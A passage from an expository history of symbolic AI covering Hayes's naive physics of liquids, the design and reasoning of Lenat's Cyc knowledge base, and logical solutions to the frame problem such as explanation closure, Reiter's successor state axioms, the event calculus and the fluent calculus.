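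Liquids were Hayes's most detailed example. They are awkward because they have no shape of their own and are hard to count. If somebody pours two cups of water into a jug, there is one body of water where there had been two. Hayes therefore described the spaces that a liquid can occupy, such as the inside of a cup. Two of his axioms come roughly to this:

```
Liquid(l) ∧ Space(s) → None ≤ Amount(l, s) ≤ Capacity(s)
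Full(s) ↔ ∃l [ Amount(l, s) = Capacity(s) ]
```

A space cannot hold more liquid than its capacity, and it is full when the amount of some liquid in it equals that capacity. Suppose somebody empties a kettle containing eight cupfuls of water into one cup. The cup can hold only one cupful, so if the total amount of water stays the same, the other seven must be somewhere else. Inferring that they are on the table and the floor requires additional axioms about pouring, support and how liquids spread.

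A theory of moving liquids must also distinguish a liquid object from a piece of liquid. A river is a liquid object, and remains the same river while different pieces of water pass through it. Hayes returned to the subject years later in the mailing-list message *Re: Question about ontology*, with the example of filling a bottle. The column of liquid entering through the open top occupies a piece of free space, which the theory also has to describe. He thought that people could axiomatise all of this "naive geometry", but that it gets "rather complicated". In *Pouring Liquids*, Davis (2008) needed 35 axioms to specify a single scenario, for which he proved that some of the liquid ends up in a pitcher and the rest in a pail.

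Hayes also tried to avoid the frame problem by replacing the situations of the situation calculus with "histories", which are bounded pieces of space and time. A situation covers the whole universe, so after every action one has to account for everything the action did not change. The history of a pouring includes the kettle, the cup and the space between them for a few seconds. A vase upstairs has its own history, and if the two histories never meet, the pouring cannot affect the vase. Nobody has to write a frame axiom about vases and kettles, but the reasoner has to work out which histories meet, which can itself be hard.

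Adding more axioms could not settle what belonged in the programme. Hayes knew that naive physics is false in places. It rules out siphons, for instance, and most people are surprised when they first see one work. People also differ in what they believe and cannot always put it into words, and the researchers had all studied real physics. Hayes once spent two hours debating whether a picture hanging on the wall of a room is *in* the room. Even when everyone agrees on a fact, it can be unclear how general the axiom should be. For example, anyone who bakes knows that thinner dough makes more biscuits. A researcher could write that down as an axiom or derive it from facts about volume and area that people learn at school.

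Hayes had imagined a committee whose members would each formalise one cluster of related concepts and meet to fit the pieces together. Many researchers admired the plan, but hardly anyone followed it, and the committee never met. Those who continued to formalise everyday physics mostly chose small domains, such as rigid objects or cutting, and judged a theory by whether it justified the right inferences.

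### Why Lenat began Cyc

Lenat's work on common sense grew out of his programs that made discoveries. His doctoral program, AM, started with elementary ideas about sets and used heuristics (rules of thumb about what was worth exploring) to arrive at concepts such as prime numbers. After that it produced less and less of interest, because its heuristics suited the concepts it had started with better than the ones it had reached. Its successor, EURISKO, could also revise its heuristics. It won tournaments of a space-battle game with tactics that no human player had thought of, but it too eventually stopped producing new ideas. Lenat concluded that such programs needed far more knowledge.

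In 1984 Lenat began to build a program with general knowledge at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, hoped that it would overcome two problems with expert systems, which are programs with rules for one narrow field. These systems were brittle, meaning that they failed on problems their builders had not foreseen, and adding knowledge to them took a lot of labour. A program with general knowledge could fall back on it when its specialised rules failed, and its builders could enter a new item by copying and editing a similar one. The program was to help by drawing analogies. If it contained the fact that medicine resembles warfare, and a rule about using infiltrators to weaken an enemy from within, it could suggest a matching rule about treating infections.

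The team began with encyclopedia articles, but it most wanted the knowledge that encyclopedia writers assume their readers already have. Lenat and colleagues illustrated this with two sentences that McCarthy had pointed out to them: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. This inference depends on knowing that people react only to events they are aware of, that only living people are aware of anything, and that news of famous people travels, especially to their old enemies. To explain why news travels, the team had to add people's motives, such as curiosity and wanting to seem important.

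A one-volume encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, mostly one paragraph long. Lenat and colleagues estimated that encoding them at a paragraph a day would take about 150 person-years, and they expected to be largely finished within a decade. In the autumn of 1985, each new article required dozens of new common-sense concepts. They guessed that after a few thousand articles this would fall to one new concept for every ten articles. They wrote that if it did not fall, that would be an interesting finding about common sense. The intended size soon grew. *Cyc: Toward Programs with Common Sense*, which describes the first five years, gives a target on the order of 100 million axioms.

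Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, recalled that he had expected to enter a million axioms by hand, after which the program would know enough to learn by reading, beginning in the mid-1990s. It could not read from the start because understanding a text already takes common sense. For example, "they" refers to the police in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", but to the demonstrators if "feared" is replaced with "advocated". By 1995, after a person-century of work, the knowledge base had about a million general assertions and 100,000 concepts. Lenat wrote that the project was "moving toward the transition point" and that his hopes for the next ten years were very high.

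### From frames to logic

At first the team stored knowledge in frames. A frame is a record for one concept, made up of named slots and their values. The frame for irrigating, for example, had Water as the thing transported, Ground as the destination and Plants as the recipients.

The number of slots could grow quickly. Lenat and colleagues found six possible meanings in the encyclopedia's statement that grebes have small wings. For example, the wings might be short compared with a metre rule, with the wings of other aquatic birds, or with the rest of the grebe's body. The intended meaning was that a grebe's wings are small in proportion to its body by the standards of aquatic birds. Each meaning got its own kind of slot, with a definition showing how to calculate it from the others.

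Adding slots could not solve every problem, because a slot links a frame to a value. This makes it awkward to state a relation among three things, such as that Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio. Lenat lists other statements that caused trouble, including what one country believes another wants, "every married person married someone", and statements about other statements, such as that an expert entered most of the rules on meningitis in 1975. By the late 1980s the team had moved to CycL, a language based on first-order logic with some extensions. Lenat insisted that the reasons were practical, not aesthetic. In 1986 McCarthy had bet that anyone who started with something other than logic would end up reintroducing most of it, as Cyc's builders did.

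### CycL and the ontology

A CycL statement is a list in parentheses with the predicate first. Cyc's basic division is between individuals, such as Martin Luther, and collections, such as the collection of all dogs. *isa* puts a thing in a collection, and *genls* (for "generalises to") puts one collection inside another. So (isa Rex Dog) means that Rex is a dog, and (genls Dog Mammal) means that all dogs are mammals. Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc*, give the rule that connects the two, here without its explicit "for all":

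```
(implies
  (and (genls ?TYPE1 ?TYPE2)
       (isa ?X ?TYPE1))
  (isa ?X ?TYPE2))
```

Names with a question mark are variables. If ?TYPE1 is Dog, ?TYPE2 is Mammal and ?X is Rex, it follows that Rex is a mammal. Whatever the knowledge base contains about mammals in general then applies to Rex, and nobody has to enter it again for dogs.

Predicates have descriptions of their own. These are the ones for *biologicalMother*:

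```
(isa biologicalMother IrreflexiveBinaryPredicate)
(arg1Isa biologicalMother Animal)
(arg2Isa biologicalMother FemaleAnimal)
```

The predicate takes two arguments, an animal and its mother. The mother must be a female animal, and no animal can be its own mother. Constraints like these let Cyc reject the formal equivalent of "Julia gave birth to a prime number" without a special rule about people and numbers.

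Functions build names for new concepts from existing ones. Lenat's example is LiquidForm(nitrogen), which avoids adding a separate term for liquid nitrogen. Matuszek and colleagues similarly construct the collection of all ambassadors to Turkey from Ambassador, Turkey and the relation between them.

Cyc's ontology, the list of kinds of thing and relations that its statements can use, has three layers. The upper layer is the smallest and contains the most general concepts, such as time, events and kinds of relation. It distinguishes, for example, between stuff and objects: half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. The middle layer covers everyday matters such as social gatherings, which must have attendees who communicate with each other, so people waiting for a lift do not normally count. Most of the knowledge is in the lower layer, which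 includes chemistry and facts about particular people and countries.

To test how much Cyc's existing concepts could express, Matuszek and colleagues encoded an event from 1520, when Luther burned a papal document in front of at least forty students. They added a name for the gathering and classified it as a social gathering, which made it an event with attendees. The date, the town, Luther and the concept of a student were already in the knowledge base. They described the burned object as one copy of the document, since burning a copy of a text such as *Moby Dick* does not destroy the text itself. Without this distinction, Cyc would have inferred that the Pope's text no longer existed.

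In *CYC*, the philosopher Copeland thought Cyc's ontology was too hasty. His example was gold, which Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha had defined in 1990 as the set of all its instances, such as rings, nuggets and teeth. Under this definition, if all the gold in the universe vanished except Copeland's gold teeth, the substance gold would be identical with the set of those teeth, because sets with the same members are identical. The definition also fails on questions about what might have been. If gold is valuable, Copeland's buckle would have been valuable had it been gold. But if "gold is valuable" only describes the members of the set, it implies nothing about the buckle, which is not gold.

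Copeland predicted that such simplifications would disrupt the system as it grew. Lenat chose to cover the common cases of each problem rather than look for a single general solution. The definition of gold does no harm when the question is whether a particular ring will melt. The buckle example is more damaging, because people often ask what something would be like if it were made of another material.

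### From a fact to an answer

One of the everyday facts in Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, is that people love their children. In CycL's notation it looks like this:

```
(implies
  (and (isa ?X Person)
       (parent ?X ?Y))
  (loves ?X ?Y))
```

*implies* means "if the first part holds, so does the second", and *and* means that both of its parts hold. ?X and ?Y can stand for anything, since no quantifier restricts them. *Person* is a collection, while *parent* and *loves* are predicates. The order of their arguments matters, so (parent ?X ?Y) means that ?X is the parent of ?Y. The whole rule means that any person who is the parent of something loves it.

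Lenat and Marcus use this rule to answer a question. A person, p, sees her daughter, d, take her first step. Is p smiling? The description of the event, e, includes the facts that p sees e, that d is walking in e and that d did not walk in any earlier event. Six rules are available:

- A1: People love their children.
- A2: People are happy when they learn that somebody they love has accomplished something significant.
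- A3: People smile when they are happy about something.
- A4: A person's first step counts as a significant accomplishment.
- A5: Someone who sees an event knows who is doing what.
- A6: A person's daughter is one of their children.

Cyc's method here is the same as QA3's. It adds the negation of the answer, "p is not smiling during e", and looks for a contradiction. The chain of reasoning goes like this:

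| Conclusion | What it follows from |
|---|---|
| d is p's child | d is p's daughter; A6 |
| p loves d | d is p's child; A1 |
| p knows that d is walking | p sees e; A5 |
| d has accomplished something significant | d never walked before; A4 |
| p is happy | the three lines above; A2 |
| p is smiling | p is happy; A3 |

The last line contradicts the added statement, so the answer is yes. If the user asks why, Cyc can show the chain of reasoning, translated into rather stiff English.

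Writing out the chain also reveals a gap. A5 establishes that p knows her daughter is walking, but A2 requires her to know that this is an accomplishment, which means knowing that the girl has not walked before. Lenat and Marcus present their example as a sketch, and a full version would need another rule, perhaps that parents usually know what their small children can do. The work was so slow partly because people don't notice they are using such knowledge until a proof fails without it.

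### One rule in place of a hundred million

Cyc's ontologists, the company's name for the people who wrote its axioms, generalised facts before entering them. They might start from a sentence such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." A reader knows that the wet head is the horse's because horses have heads and barns don't. The ontologist would then generalise the rule from horses to animals. Similarly, "different horses don't share a leg" became "different physical objects don't share physical parts". This rule is a default because it has exceptions, such as the wall between two adjoining houses.

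The most striking saving came from a rule about species. How does Cyc know that Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse are not the same individual? Somebody could enter the fact, but Lenat and Marcus reckon that there would be more than 10²⁰ facts of that kind. "No moose is a mouse" would cover every moose and every mouse at once, but there are about 10,000 common types of living thing, and so on the order of 10,000 × 10,000, or a hundred million, such rules. The ontologists instead gave Cyc the standard biological classification and one further rule, roughly of this form:

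```
(implies
  (and (isa ?A BiologicalTaxon)
       (isa ?B BiologicalTaxon)
       (unknown (genls ?A ?B))
       (unknown (genls ?B ?A)))
  (disjointWith ?A ?B))
```

By default, Cyc treats two biological groups as disjoint, meaning they have no members in common, unless its knowledge base contains a chain of links that puts one inside the other. No such chain connects moose and mouse, so Cyc infers that Bullwinkle, a moose, cannot be Mickey, a mouse.

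Like the law of inertia, the rule draws conclusions from missing information, so an omission can lead to a false conclusion. If somebody forgot to link whales to mammals, Cyc would infer that no whale is a mammal. The rule can therefore replace a hundred million others only if the classification it relies on is complete.

Lenat describes a weaker version for jobs. Cyc had about a thousand occupations, with links such as "surgeons are doctors". One more assertion, that other pairs of occupations are more or less unconnected, replaced about a million rules like "surgeons are rarely masons". The wording has to be weaker because a surgeon might also be a mason, whereas no moose is also a mouse. Lenat therefore thought the number of axioms was a poor measure of what a knowledge base contains.

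### Microtheories

You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Exceptions include a dark room, where you can't see noses, and heart surgery, where you can see a heart. At first the Cyc team kept all assertions in one common pool, and had to rewrite each one so that it held in every context. Later it divided the knowledge base into contexts called microtheories. The assertions in a microtheory share assumptions, such as that there is enough light and that everyone is awake and in reasonable health.

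The shared assumptions make individual assertions shorter, so those in a microtheory for 2023 do not each need to begin with "in 2023". Microtheories also separate statements that would otherwise contradict each other. Cyc can name several Jedi when reasoning about *Star Wars* and answer that there are none when reasoning about the real world. If a new assertion contradicts an old one, a software tool alerts the ontologist, who can often resolve the conflict by putting the two assertions in different microtheories.

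Microtheories are terms in CycL, so there can be rules about them. The microtheory for Canadian professional hockey specialises those for hockey, Canadian sports and professional sports, and inherits what is true in them. Combining knowledge from microtheories that are not related in this way is harder. If P is true in one microtheory and "P implies Q" is true in another, Cyc needs rules for deciding where it may conclude Q. When Cyc moves an assertion to a new microtheory, it has to add as conditions any assumptions that the new microtheory doesn't share. "You can see people's noses" becomes "if there is enough light, you can see people's noses".

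Microtheories limit the damage from a contradiction. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, so two conflicting entries could in principle make a single large theory useless. But microtheories also remove the need to make the whole knowledge base consistent. Hayes had wanted one uniform theory of the physical world, whereas Lenat settled for several models of time, each in its own microtheory, which together covered the common cases.

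### Arguments for and against

Nearly everything in Cyc is a default. At first each assertion had a numerical degree of certainty, but Lenat found that nobody knows whether the chance of seeing someone's nose but not their heart is 0.99982 or some other high number. Builders of expert systems had learned to adjust the fourth and fifth decimal places so that one rule would just outweigh another. With dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, the scheme became unmanageable, because any two numbers can be compared whether or not anyone intended the comparison. The team kept numbers only where it had statistics. Other assertions were true by default, and the ontologists could add that one assertion was less likely than another.

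To answer a question, Cyc collects arguments for and against each possible answer and applies further rules to decide which to prefer. In Lenat and Marcus's example, Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, in the Basque Country. Most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, which is an argument that Fred does. If most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque at home, that is an argument that he speaks Basque, and Cyc prefers it because it is more specific. The argument that he does not speak Basque because few people in the world do is very general, so it loses too.

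In Reiter's default logic, the two main rules about Fred would be defaults that produce two extensions, one for each language, unless the author added an exception to the Spanish rule for residents of Vitoria. Cyc reaches the answer without that exception because it prefers the more specific rule. That preference would not settle whether Nixon is a pacifist, since being a Quaker is no more specific than being a Republican.

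The other preferences are less convincing. One is for constructive arguments, which identify the thing they prove to exist. The argument that at least two people in a building of 367 must share a birthday is not constructive, because it doesn't show which two. Copeland could not see why Lenat and Guha thought this preference would help to settle contradictions. He also argued more generally that weighing arguments is only as good as the criteria for weighing them. Circumscription defines in advance which conclusions follow from a set of axioms, whereas in Cyc the answer also depends on which arguments the program finds and how its rules rank them.

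### Special-purpose reasoners

Reasoning in an expressive language is slow. Most builders of such systems restrict the language to speed up inference, but Lenat refused to. The Cyc team instead separated the system's knowledge from its reasoning methods. People write every assertion in CycL at what the team called the epistemological level. At the heuristic level, the program can keep extra copies of the same knowledge in other forms, along with reasoning modules that each handle one kind of problem quickly.

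To work out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general theorem prover would have to link Austin to Texas, Texas to the United States, and so on, possibly through dozens of steps. One of Cyc's modules works out all such chains in advance for every relation that behaves like "is located in" and stores the results, so it can answer in a single step. Other modules solve sets of linear equations or balance chemical equations. Cyc gives a problem to the fastest module that can make some progress on it, then does the same with whatever remains, until it has an answer or runs out of time. It had 20 modules in 1989 and more than 1,100 in 2023.

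The team often added a module when Cyc gave the right answers too slowly. The team showed Cyc's chain of reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided such a cumbersome route. For chemical equations, the experts' answer led to a special notation and an algorithm for using it.

Cyc kept its general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat eventually noticed that the prover had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, over decades. The team switched it off about ten years before he and Marcus published their paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

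Bobrow and Stefik argued in 1987 that deduction can check a reasoning step, but that finding useful steps takes methods built around particular kinds of knowledge. Cyc's experience supports their argument. It also supports part of Hayes's position, since the team kept a single neutral language for stating knowledge while changing the methods used to reason with it. But to get answers from that knowledge, people also had to program the reasoning modules, often one application at a time.

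The drawback was that Cyc could miss conclusions that follow from its knowledge base. Copeland pointed out that its general inference method was guaranteed to work only for Horn clauses, which are roughly rules with a single definite conclusion. Suppose the knowledge base records that either water in the fuel or a flat battery caused an engine to stop, but not which. Cyc may be unable to conclude that *something* caused it to stop. Moore and Nilsson had defended logic as a way to handle this kind of incomplete knowledge, which CycL can express but Cyc's inference engine, the program that derives answers from the knowledge base, could not always use.

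### How Cyc carries facts through time

Lenat and Marcus describe the persistence of facts as a matter of likelihood. If you learn that somebody owns a house today, you can estimate how likely she is to own it in three years, or to have owned it two years ago. Most such estimates fall with distance from the known date, following one curve for the future and another for the past. The shape and steepness of the curves depend on the kind of fact, since people own a house for years but sit in a particular chair for minutes or hours. Certain events interrupt a curve, as when the owner divorces and sells the house.

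If 7 per cent of owners sell in any given year, the chance that this owner still has her house after three years is 0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93, or about 80 per cent, and after ten years it is about 48 per cent. Under the law of inertia, she still owns it after ten years, or a hundred, unless the knowledge base contains a reason to think otherwise. The law works well when the knowledge base records every relevant event, as in a planning problem where the program's own actions are the only ones. A decay curve suits the ordinary case where many events go unreported.

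This approach also needs fewer curves than frame axioms. The household with 20 actions and 50 fluents needed 940 frame axioms. With two curves for each fluent, it would need 100 curves, and adding another action would not add any. Somebody still has to supply the shapes and rates, and for many facts there are no statistics to take them from. Lenat objected to numerical certainties for the same reason.

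The curves also do not solve the frame problem by themselves, because they only give the chance that a fact changes for unknown reasons, not whether a known action changes it. In the Yale shooting problem, a newly loaded gun is very likely to be loaded a moment later, and a living man is very likely to be still alive. A reasoner also has to recognise that shooting overrides the expectation that the man stays alive, while waiting does not override the expectation that the gun stays loaded.

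Guha proposed that Cyc should use its causal statements to choose between possible outcomes. According to Copeland's account, Cyc would choose the outcome with the fewest changes that no causal statement covers. Cyc has a causal statement that being shot with a loaded gun causes death, so Fred's death is covered. If Cyc has no statement about how a gun might become unloaded during the wait, that change is not covered, and Cyc correctly concludes that Fred is dead.

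Copeland objected that this works only while Cyc lacks relevant knowledge. Once somebody adds the common-sense fact that taking the bullets out of a gun unloads it, Fred's death and the gun's unloading both have a possible cause, and the criterion no longer favours either outcome. This is a serious flaw in a system whose builders planned to keep adding knowledge. Requiring that the cause actually occur in the outcome might repair the criterion. Fred's death would meet this requirement, because somebody fires a loaded gun at him. The unloading would fail it if nobody removed the bullets, but the story neither mentions their removal nor rules it out. Cyc would therefore need a default rule that no unmentioned action took place, as well as a rule about which facts persist.

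## 1986 to 2015: logical solutions to the frame problem

The first solutions to the Yale shooting problem appeared within months. Some researchers kept default reasoning but changed what it minimised, or in what order. Others returned to classical logic and wrote theories that state, for each fluent, everything that can change it. Both approaches produced working solutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as more or less solved, though many philosophers think the real problem is a different one.

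### Late changes and few causes

Yoav Shoham built his preference for late change into a logic. Comparing two models of a story means finding the earliest abnormality that appears in only one of them and preferring the model without it. In the shooting story, the unintended model has an abnormality during the wait and the intended one has none until the shot, so the intended model, in which Fred dies, is preferred.

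The same rule goes wrong when a story ends with an observation. In an example Henry Kautz published in 1986, a man parks his car in the morning and finds it gone in the evening. Parked cars normally stay where they are, so something abnormal must have happened. Shoham's rule places that event as late as possible, which implies that the car vanished just before the man came back. A person would conclude only that somebody took it sometime during the day. McCarthy had warned in 1986 that such a ranking would not suit a program that reasons about the past.

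Lifschitz proposed in 1987 to minimise causes. His theories include general statements about which actions change which fluents, with no situation argument. For the shooting story they come to this, with McCarthy's addition that firing a gun unloads it:

```
Causes(load, loaded, true)
Causes(shoot, loaded, false)
Causes(shoot, alive, false)
```

A further statement makes a loaded gun a precondition of a successful shot, and a fluent keeps its value unless a successful action causes it to change. Circumscribing *Causes* leaves only the three entries about loading and shooting. A model in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait would need a fourth, Causes(wait, loaded, false). In Hanks and McDermott's version, the model with an abnormal wait avoided an abnormal shot, so both models were minimal. Here the fourth entry does not remove any of the other three, which are true in every model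 whether or not Fred dies, so the unintended model is no longer minimal.

Minimising causes can still lead to unwarranted conclusions. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, imagines a robot that drops an object, C. C breaks if it is fragile, but nobody knows whether it is. Dropping C has fewer effects if C is not fragile, so minimising causes implies that C is still in one piece and, worse, that it was never fragile. McCarthy's minimising of abnormality has the same fault.

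### Explanation closure

Schubert's own approach came from Andrew Haas, who had published it in 1987. Instead of frame axioms, Haas wrote down which actions could have produced a given change. If a robot was holding something and no longer is, it must have put the thing down or dropped it:

```
Holding(x, s) ∧ ¬Holding(x, do(a, s)) → a = putdown(x) ∨ a = drop(x)
```

Schubert named such statements explanation closure axioms, because they close off the list of possible explanations. Suppose a robot is holding a box and walks across the room. If it were no longer holding the box, then by the axiom the walk must have been an act of putting down or dropping the box. But walking is a different action from both, so the robot is still holding the box. The proof uses classical logic and needs only this axiom, the facts of the story and the assumption that actions with different names are different.

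Someone using frame axioms would need one for walking and holding, another for painting and holding, and so on for every action that doesn't affect holding. The closure axiom replaces them all, and it is short because few actions change any one fluent. Schubert argued that closure axioms take up roughly as much of a theory as its effect axioms do. He admitted that this could not be a precise theorem, since it depends on how people naturally describe actions.

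Closure axioms also handle an object, C, that may or may not be fragile. Suppose an axiom states that an unbroken object becomes broken only if the robot drops it. If C is whole in one situation and broken in the next, it follows that the robot dropped it. But if we know only that the robot dropped C, we can't infer whether it broke, which is the right result when nobody knows what C is made of. Schubert thought that people store knowledge in much this form. Almost anyone asked why the grass is wet can immediately suggest rain, a sprinkler, dew or melted snow, and not much else.

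The method also gave a logical justification for the way STRIPS leaves alone every fact that is not on an action's lists, a policy that McDermott called letting sleeping dogs lie. Schubert showed that, given suitable closure axioms, a theorem prover could prove that each fact STRIPS leaves alone is still true, so a program can safely use the fast STRIPS method.

Schubert's method depends on knowing which agents are present. In his example, a room contains a man, a robot and a cat in a box. The man walks across the room and the robot carries the box. The doormat has not changed colour, because someone would have had to paint or dye it, and neither the man nor the robot did. This inference works because the man, the robot and the cat are the only possible agents. In McCarthy and Hayes's telephone example, by contrast, the friend may go out while the caller is looking up her number, and no list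 of the caller's actions rules that out. Schubert found no uniform way to decide which agents can affect which fluents in an open world, and suspected that this might be the limit of the method.

### Reiter's successor state axioms

Haas and Schubert wrote their closure axioms by hand. In 1991 Raymond Reiter gave a procedure for producing such axioms from the effect axioms, which is what Brachman and Levesque ask of a solution to the frame problem.

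Take a fluent F. Collect every effect axiom that makes F true and join their conditions with "or" into one formula, γ⁺(a, s). It holds when doing a in s makes F true. Do the same with the axioms that make F false, to get γ⁻(a, s). The effect axioms for F now reduce to two:

```
γ⁺(a, s) → F(do(a, s))
γ⁻(a, s) → ¬F(do(a, s))
```

Next, assume that these are *all* the ways in which F can change. That gives two closure axioms:

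```
¬F(s) ∧ F(do(a, s)) → γ⁺(a, s)
F(s) ∧ ¬F(do(a, s)) → γ⁻(a, s)
```

Provided that no action makes F both true and false at once, the four formulas together are equivalent to a single one, the successor state axiom for F:

```
F(do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))
```

F is true after an action a exactly when a made it true, or it was already true and a did not make it false. First suppose F is true after a. If F was false before, the first closure axiom gives γ⁺. If F was true before, γ⁻ cannot hold, because it would have made F false. Conversely, if γ⁺ holds, F is true after a by the first effect axiom. If F was true before and γ⁻ does not hold, F is still true after a, since otherwise the second closure axiom would give γ⁻.

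The shooting story needs two successor state axioms:

```
Loaded(do(a, s)) ≡ a = load ∨ (Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ shoot)
Alive(do(a, s))  ≡ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ Loaded(s))
```

The axiom for *Alive* has no γ⁺ because no action in the story brings anyone back to life. Loading makes the gun loaded in S1. Waiting is not shooting, so the gun is still loaded in S2. Fred is alive in S2 because nobody has fired. Somebody then fires the loaded gun, so he is not alive in S3. The model in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait contradicts the first axiom, so no minimisation is needed to rule it out.

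The axioms also work backwards, which Shoham's rule could not do reliably. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, uses a small murder mystery. A nephew pours milk into his aunt's tea. She drinks it and dies of poisoning. He had no chance to poison the tea beforehand, so the poison must have been in the milk. With S1 for the situation after the mixing and S2 for the one after the drink, the relevant axioms are, slightly simplified:

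```
Poisoned(x, do(a, s)) ≡ Poisoned(x, s) ∨ ∃p ∃y [ Poisoned(y, s) ∧ a = mix(p, y, x) ]
Alive(p, do(a, s))    ≡ Alive(p, s) ∧ ¬∃x [ Poisoned(x, s) ∧ a = drink(p, x) ]
```

The aunt was alive at the start, and mixing is not drinking, so she was still alive in S1. She was dead in S2, so the second axiom implies that the tea she drank was poisoned in S1. The first axiom implies that either the tea was poisoned from the start or somebody mixed something poisonous into it. The story rules out the tea being poisoned from the start, and only the milk was mixed in, so the milk was poisonous.

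The household with 20 actions and 50 fluents needed 60 effect axioms and 940 frame axioms. Reiter's method replaces all 1,000 with 50 successor state axioms, one per fluent. Adding an axiom for each action that states when it is possible brings the total to 70. For 1,000 actions and 10,000 fluents, the total is 11,000, compared with about ten million. The 60 effects remain as conditions inside the 50 successor state axioms, so the saving depends on each action changing only a few fluents. A theory also has to state that differently named actions are different. For 20 actions that means 190 pairs, but a theorem prover can have the rule built in.

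### What completeness costs

This approach assumes that γ⁺ and γ⁻ are complete. Suppose the author forgot that taking the bullets out of a gun unloads it. The axiom for *Loaded* then entails that the gun is still loaded afterwards, because shooting is the only unloading action it recognises. Adding the missing effect as a separate axiom makes the theory contradict itself. The author has to add the effect to the original effect axioms and generate the axiom for *Loaded* again.

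Reiter's finished theory is monotonic, but the step that produces it is nonmonotonic, because adding an effect axiom before that step can remove a conclusion, just as adding a fact can in default logic. Reiter thus confined default reasoning to one mechanical operation that an author carries out before any proof begins, which has the advantage that proofs no longer require a test of what is consistent with everything else.

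Generating the axioms automatically also makes them stronger than some authors would want. Reiter's procedure turns the effect axiom that fragile things break when the robot drops them into an axiom that an unbroken thing breaks *if and only if* it is fragile and the robot drops it. Schubert's closure axiom allows a sturdy thing to break as well. He insisted that his axiom is a separate fact about the world, so no general procedure could derive it from the effect axiom.

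Reiter was modest about his solution, describing it as simple "(sometimes)" in the title of his 1991 paper. He classed most of his own work as "axiom-hacking", meaning he had written sentences that gave the right results without first defining which models count as right. He was interested in what one could do with a solution, and his group in Toronto went on to build GOLOG, a family of programming languages for controlling robots, on top of the situation calculus.

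### The event calculus

Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced the event calculus in 1986, with databases especially in mind. A situation is a point in a branching tree of possible action sequences, whereas the event calculus has a single line of time and a record of what happened when. Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, presents a version in first-order logic with circumscription. Three axioms do most of the work (the arrow ← means "if"):

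```
HoldsAt(f, t) ← Initially(f) ∧ ¬Clipped(0, f, t)

HoldsAt(f, t) ← ∃a ∃r [ r < t ∧ Initiates(a, f, r) ∧ Happens(a, r)
                        ∧ ¬Clipped(r, f, t) ]

Clipped(r, f, t) ↔ ∃a ∃u [ r < u < t ∧ Terminates(a, f, u) ∧ Happens(a, u) ]
```

A fluent holds at a given time if it held at the start or an earlier event initiated it, and no event has terminated it since. A fluent is "clipped" between two times if some event between them terminates it.

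In Shanahan's version of the shooting story, somebody sneezes where Hanks and McDermott had a wait. The theory has one part about what actions do and another about what happened:

```
Initiates(load, loaded, t)
Initiates(shoot, dead, t)   ← HoldsAt(loaded, t)
Terminates(shoot, alive, t) ← HoldsAt(loaded, t)

Initially(alive)
Happens(load, T1)     Happens(sneeze, T2)     Happens(shoot, T3)
T1 < T2 < T3 < T4
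```

The axioms do not yet imply that Fred is dead at T4, because they allow a sneeze to unload the gun. They also allow events that the story does not mention, such as somebody firing the gun at the floor before T3 in a version where firing empties it. Shanahan rules out both possibilities by circumscribing the two parts separately. He minimises *Initiates* and *Terminates* in the first part, so that actions have only the effects the author listed, and *Happens* in the second, so that only the listed events occur. Sneezing therefore terminates nothing, the gun is still loaded at T3 and Fred is dead at T4.

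Keeping the parts separate avoids the Yale shooting problem. When Shanahan minimises the effects of actions, the formulas do not include the story of Fred, so the minimisation cannot make the wait abnormal in order to make the shot normal. For simple theories like this one, the circumscription amounts to turning each list of "if" statements into an "if and only if" statement. This is close to Reiter's solution, as Shanahan himself notes.

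The situation calculus and the event calculus suit different tasks. A situation is a term built from actions, so a program using the situation calculus can prove that a plan exists and extract the plan from the proof, as Green's QA3 did. It can also compare what would happen if Mr Smith sold his car with what would happen if he kept it. A planner using the event calculus works by abduction, searching for a set of *Happens* statements from which the goal would follow. The same search can explain an observation. If a car has disappeared, the program can propose a theft at any time during the day, without favouring the latest possible time.

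Minimising *Happens* can be too strong for everyday use. Miller and Morgenstern's *Problem Page* includes a challenge problem in which Alice and Bob plan a surprise present for their sister Carol's birthday, which is two weeks away. By the problem's criteria, it is a weakness if a theory concludes that nothing else happens in those two weeks, as Shanahan's would. A more careful author would have to assume only that nothing relevant to the plan happens.

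### The fluent calculus

Successor state axioms reduce how much has to be written down, but a program may still have to do a lot of work to apply them. In the murder mystery, the aunt is alive at the start, and proving that she is still alive after the mixing takes one use of the axiom for *Alive*. Carrying a hundred such facts through ten actions would take a thousand uses. Green's QA3 had the same problem with its frame axioms. Thielscher calls this the inferential frame problem, and calls the problem of writing everything down the representational frame problem.

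His remedy is to treat the state of the world as a single term. At the start of the mystery, on the assumption that the milk is poisoned, this is:

```
State(S0) = Alive(Nephew) ∘ Alive(Aunt) ∘ Poisoned(Milk) ∘ z
```

The symbol ∘ joins facts together as "and" does, and their order makes no difference. The variable z stands for everything else that is true, known or unknown, except that it may not include Poisoned(Tea). Each action has an axiom relating the state before it to the state after it. For drinking something poisonous, it is:

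```
Holds(Alive(p), s) ∧ Holds(Poisoned(x), s)
    → State(do(drink(p, x), s)) ∘ Alive(p) = State(s)
```

The state before the drink is the state after it plus the fact that the drinker is alive. Mixing in the milk adds Poisoned(Tea) to the state, and the drink takes away Alive(Aunt), which leaves

```
State(S2) = Alive(Nephew) ∘ Poisoned(Milk) ∘ Poisoned(Tea) ∘ z
```

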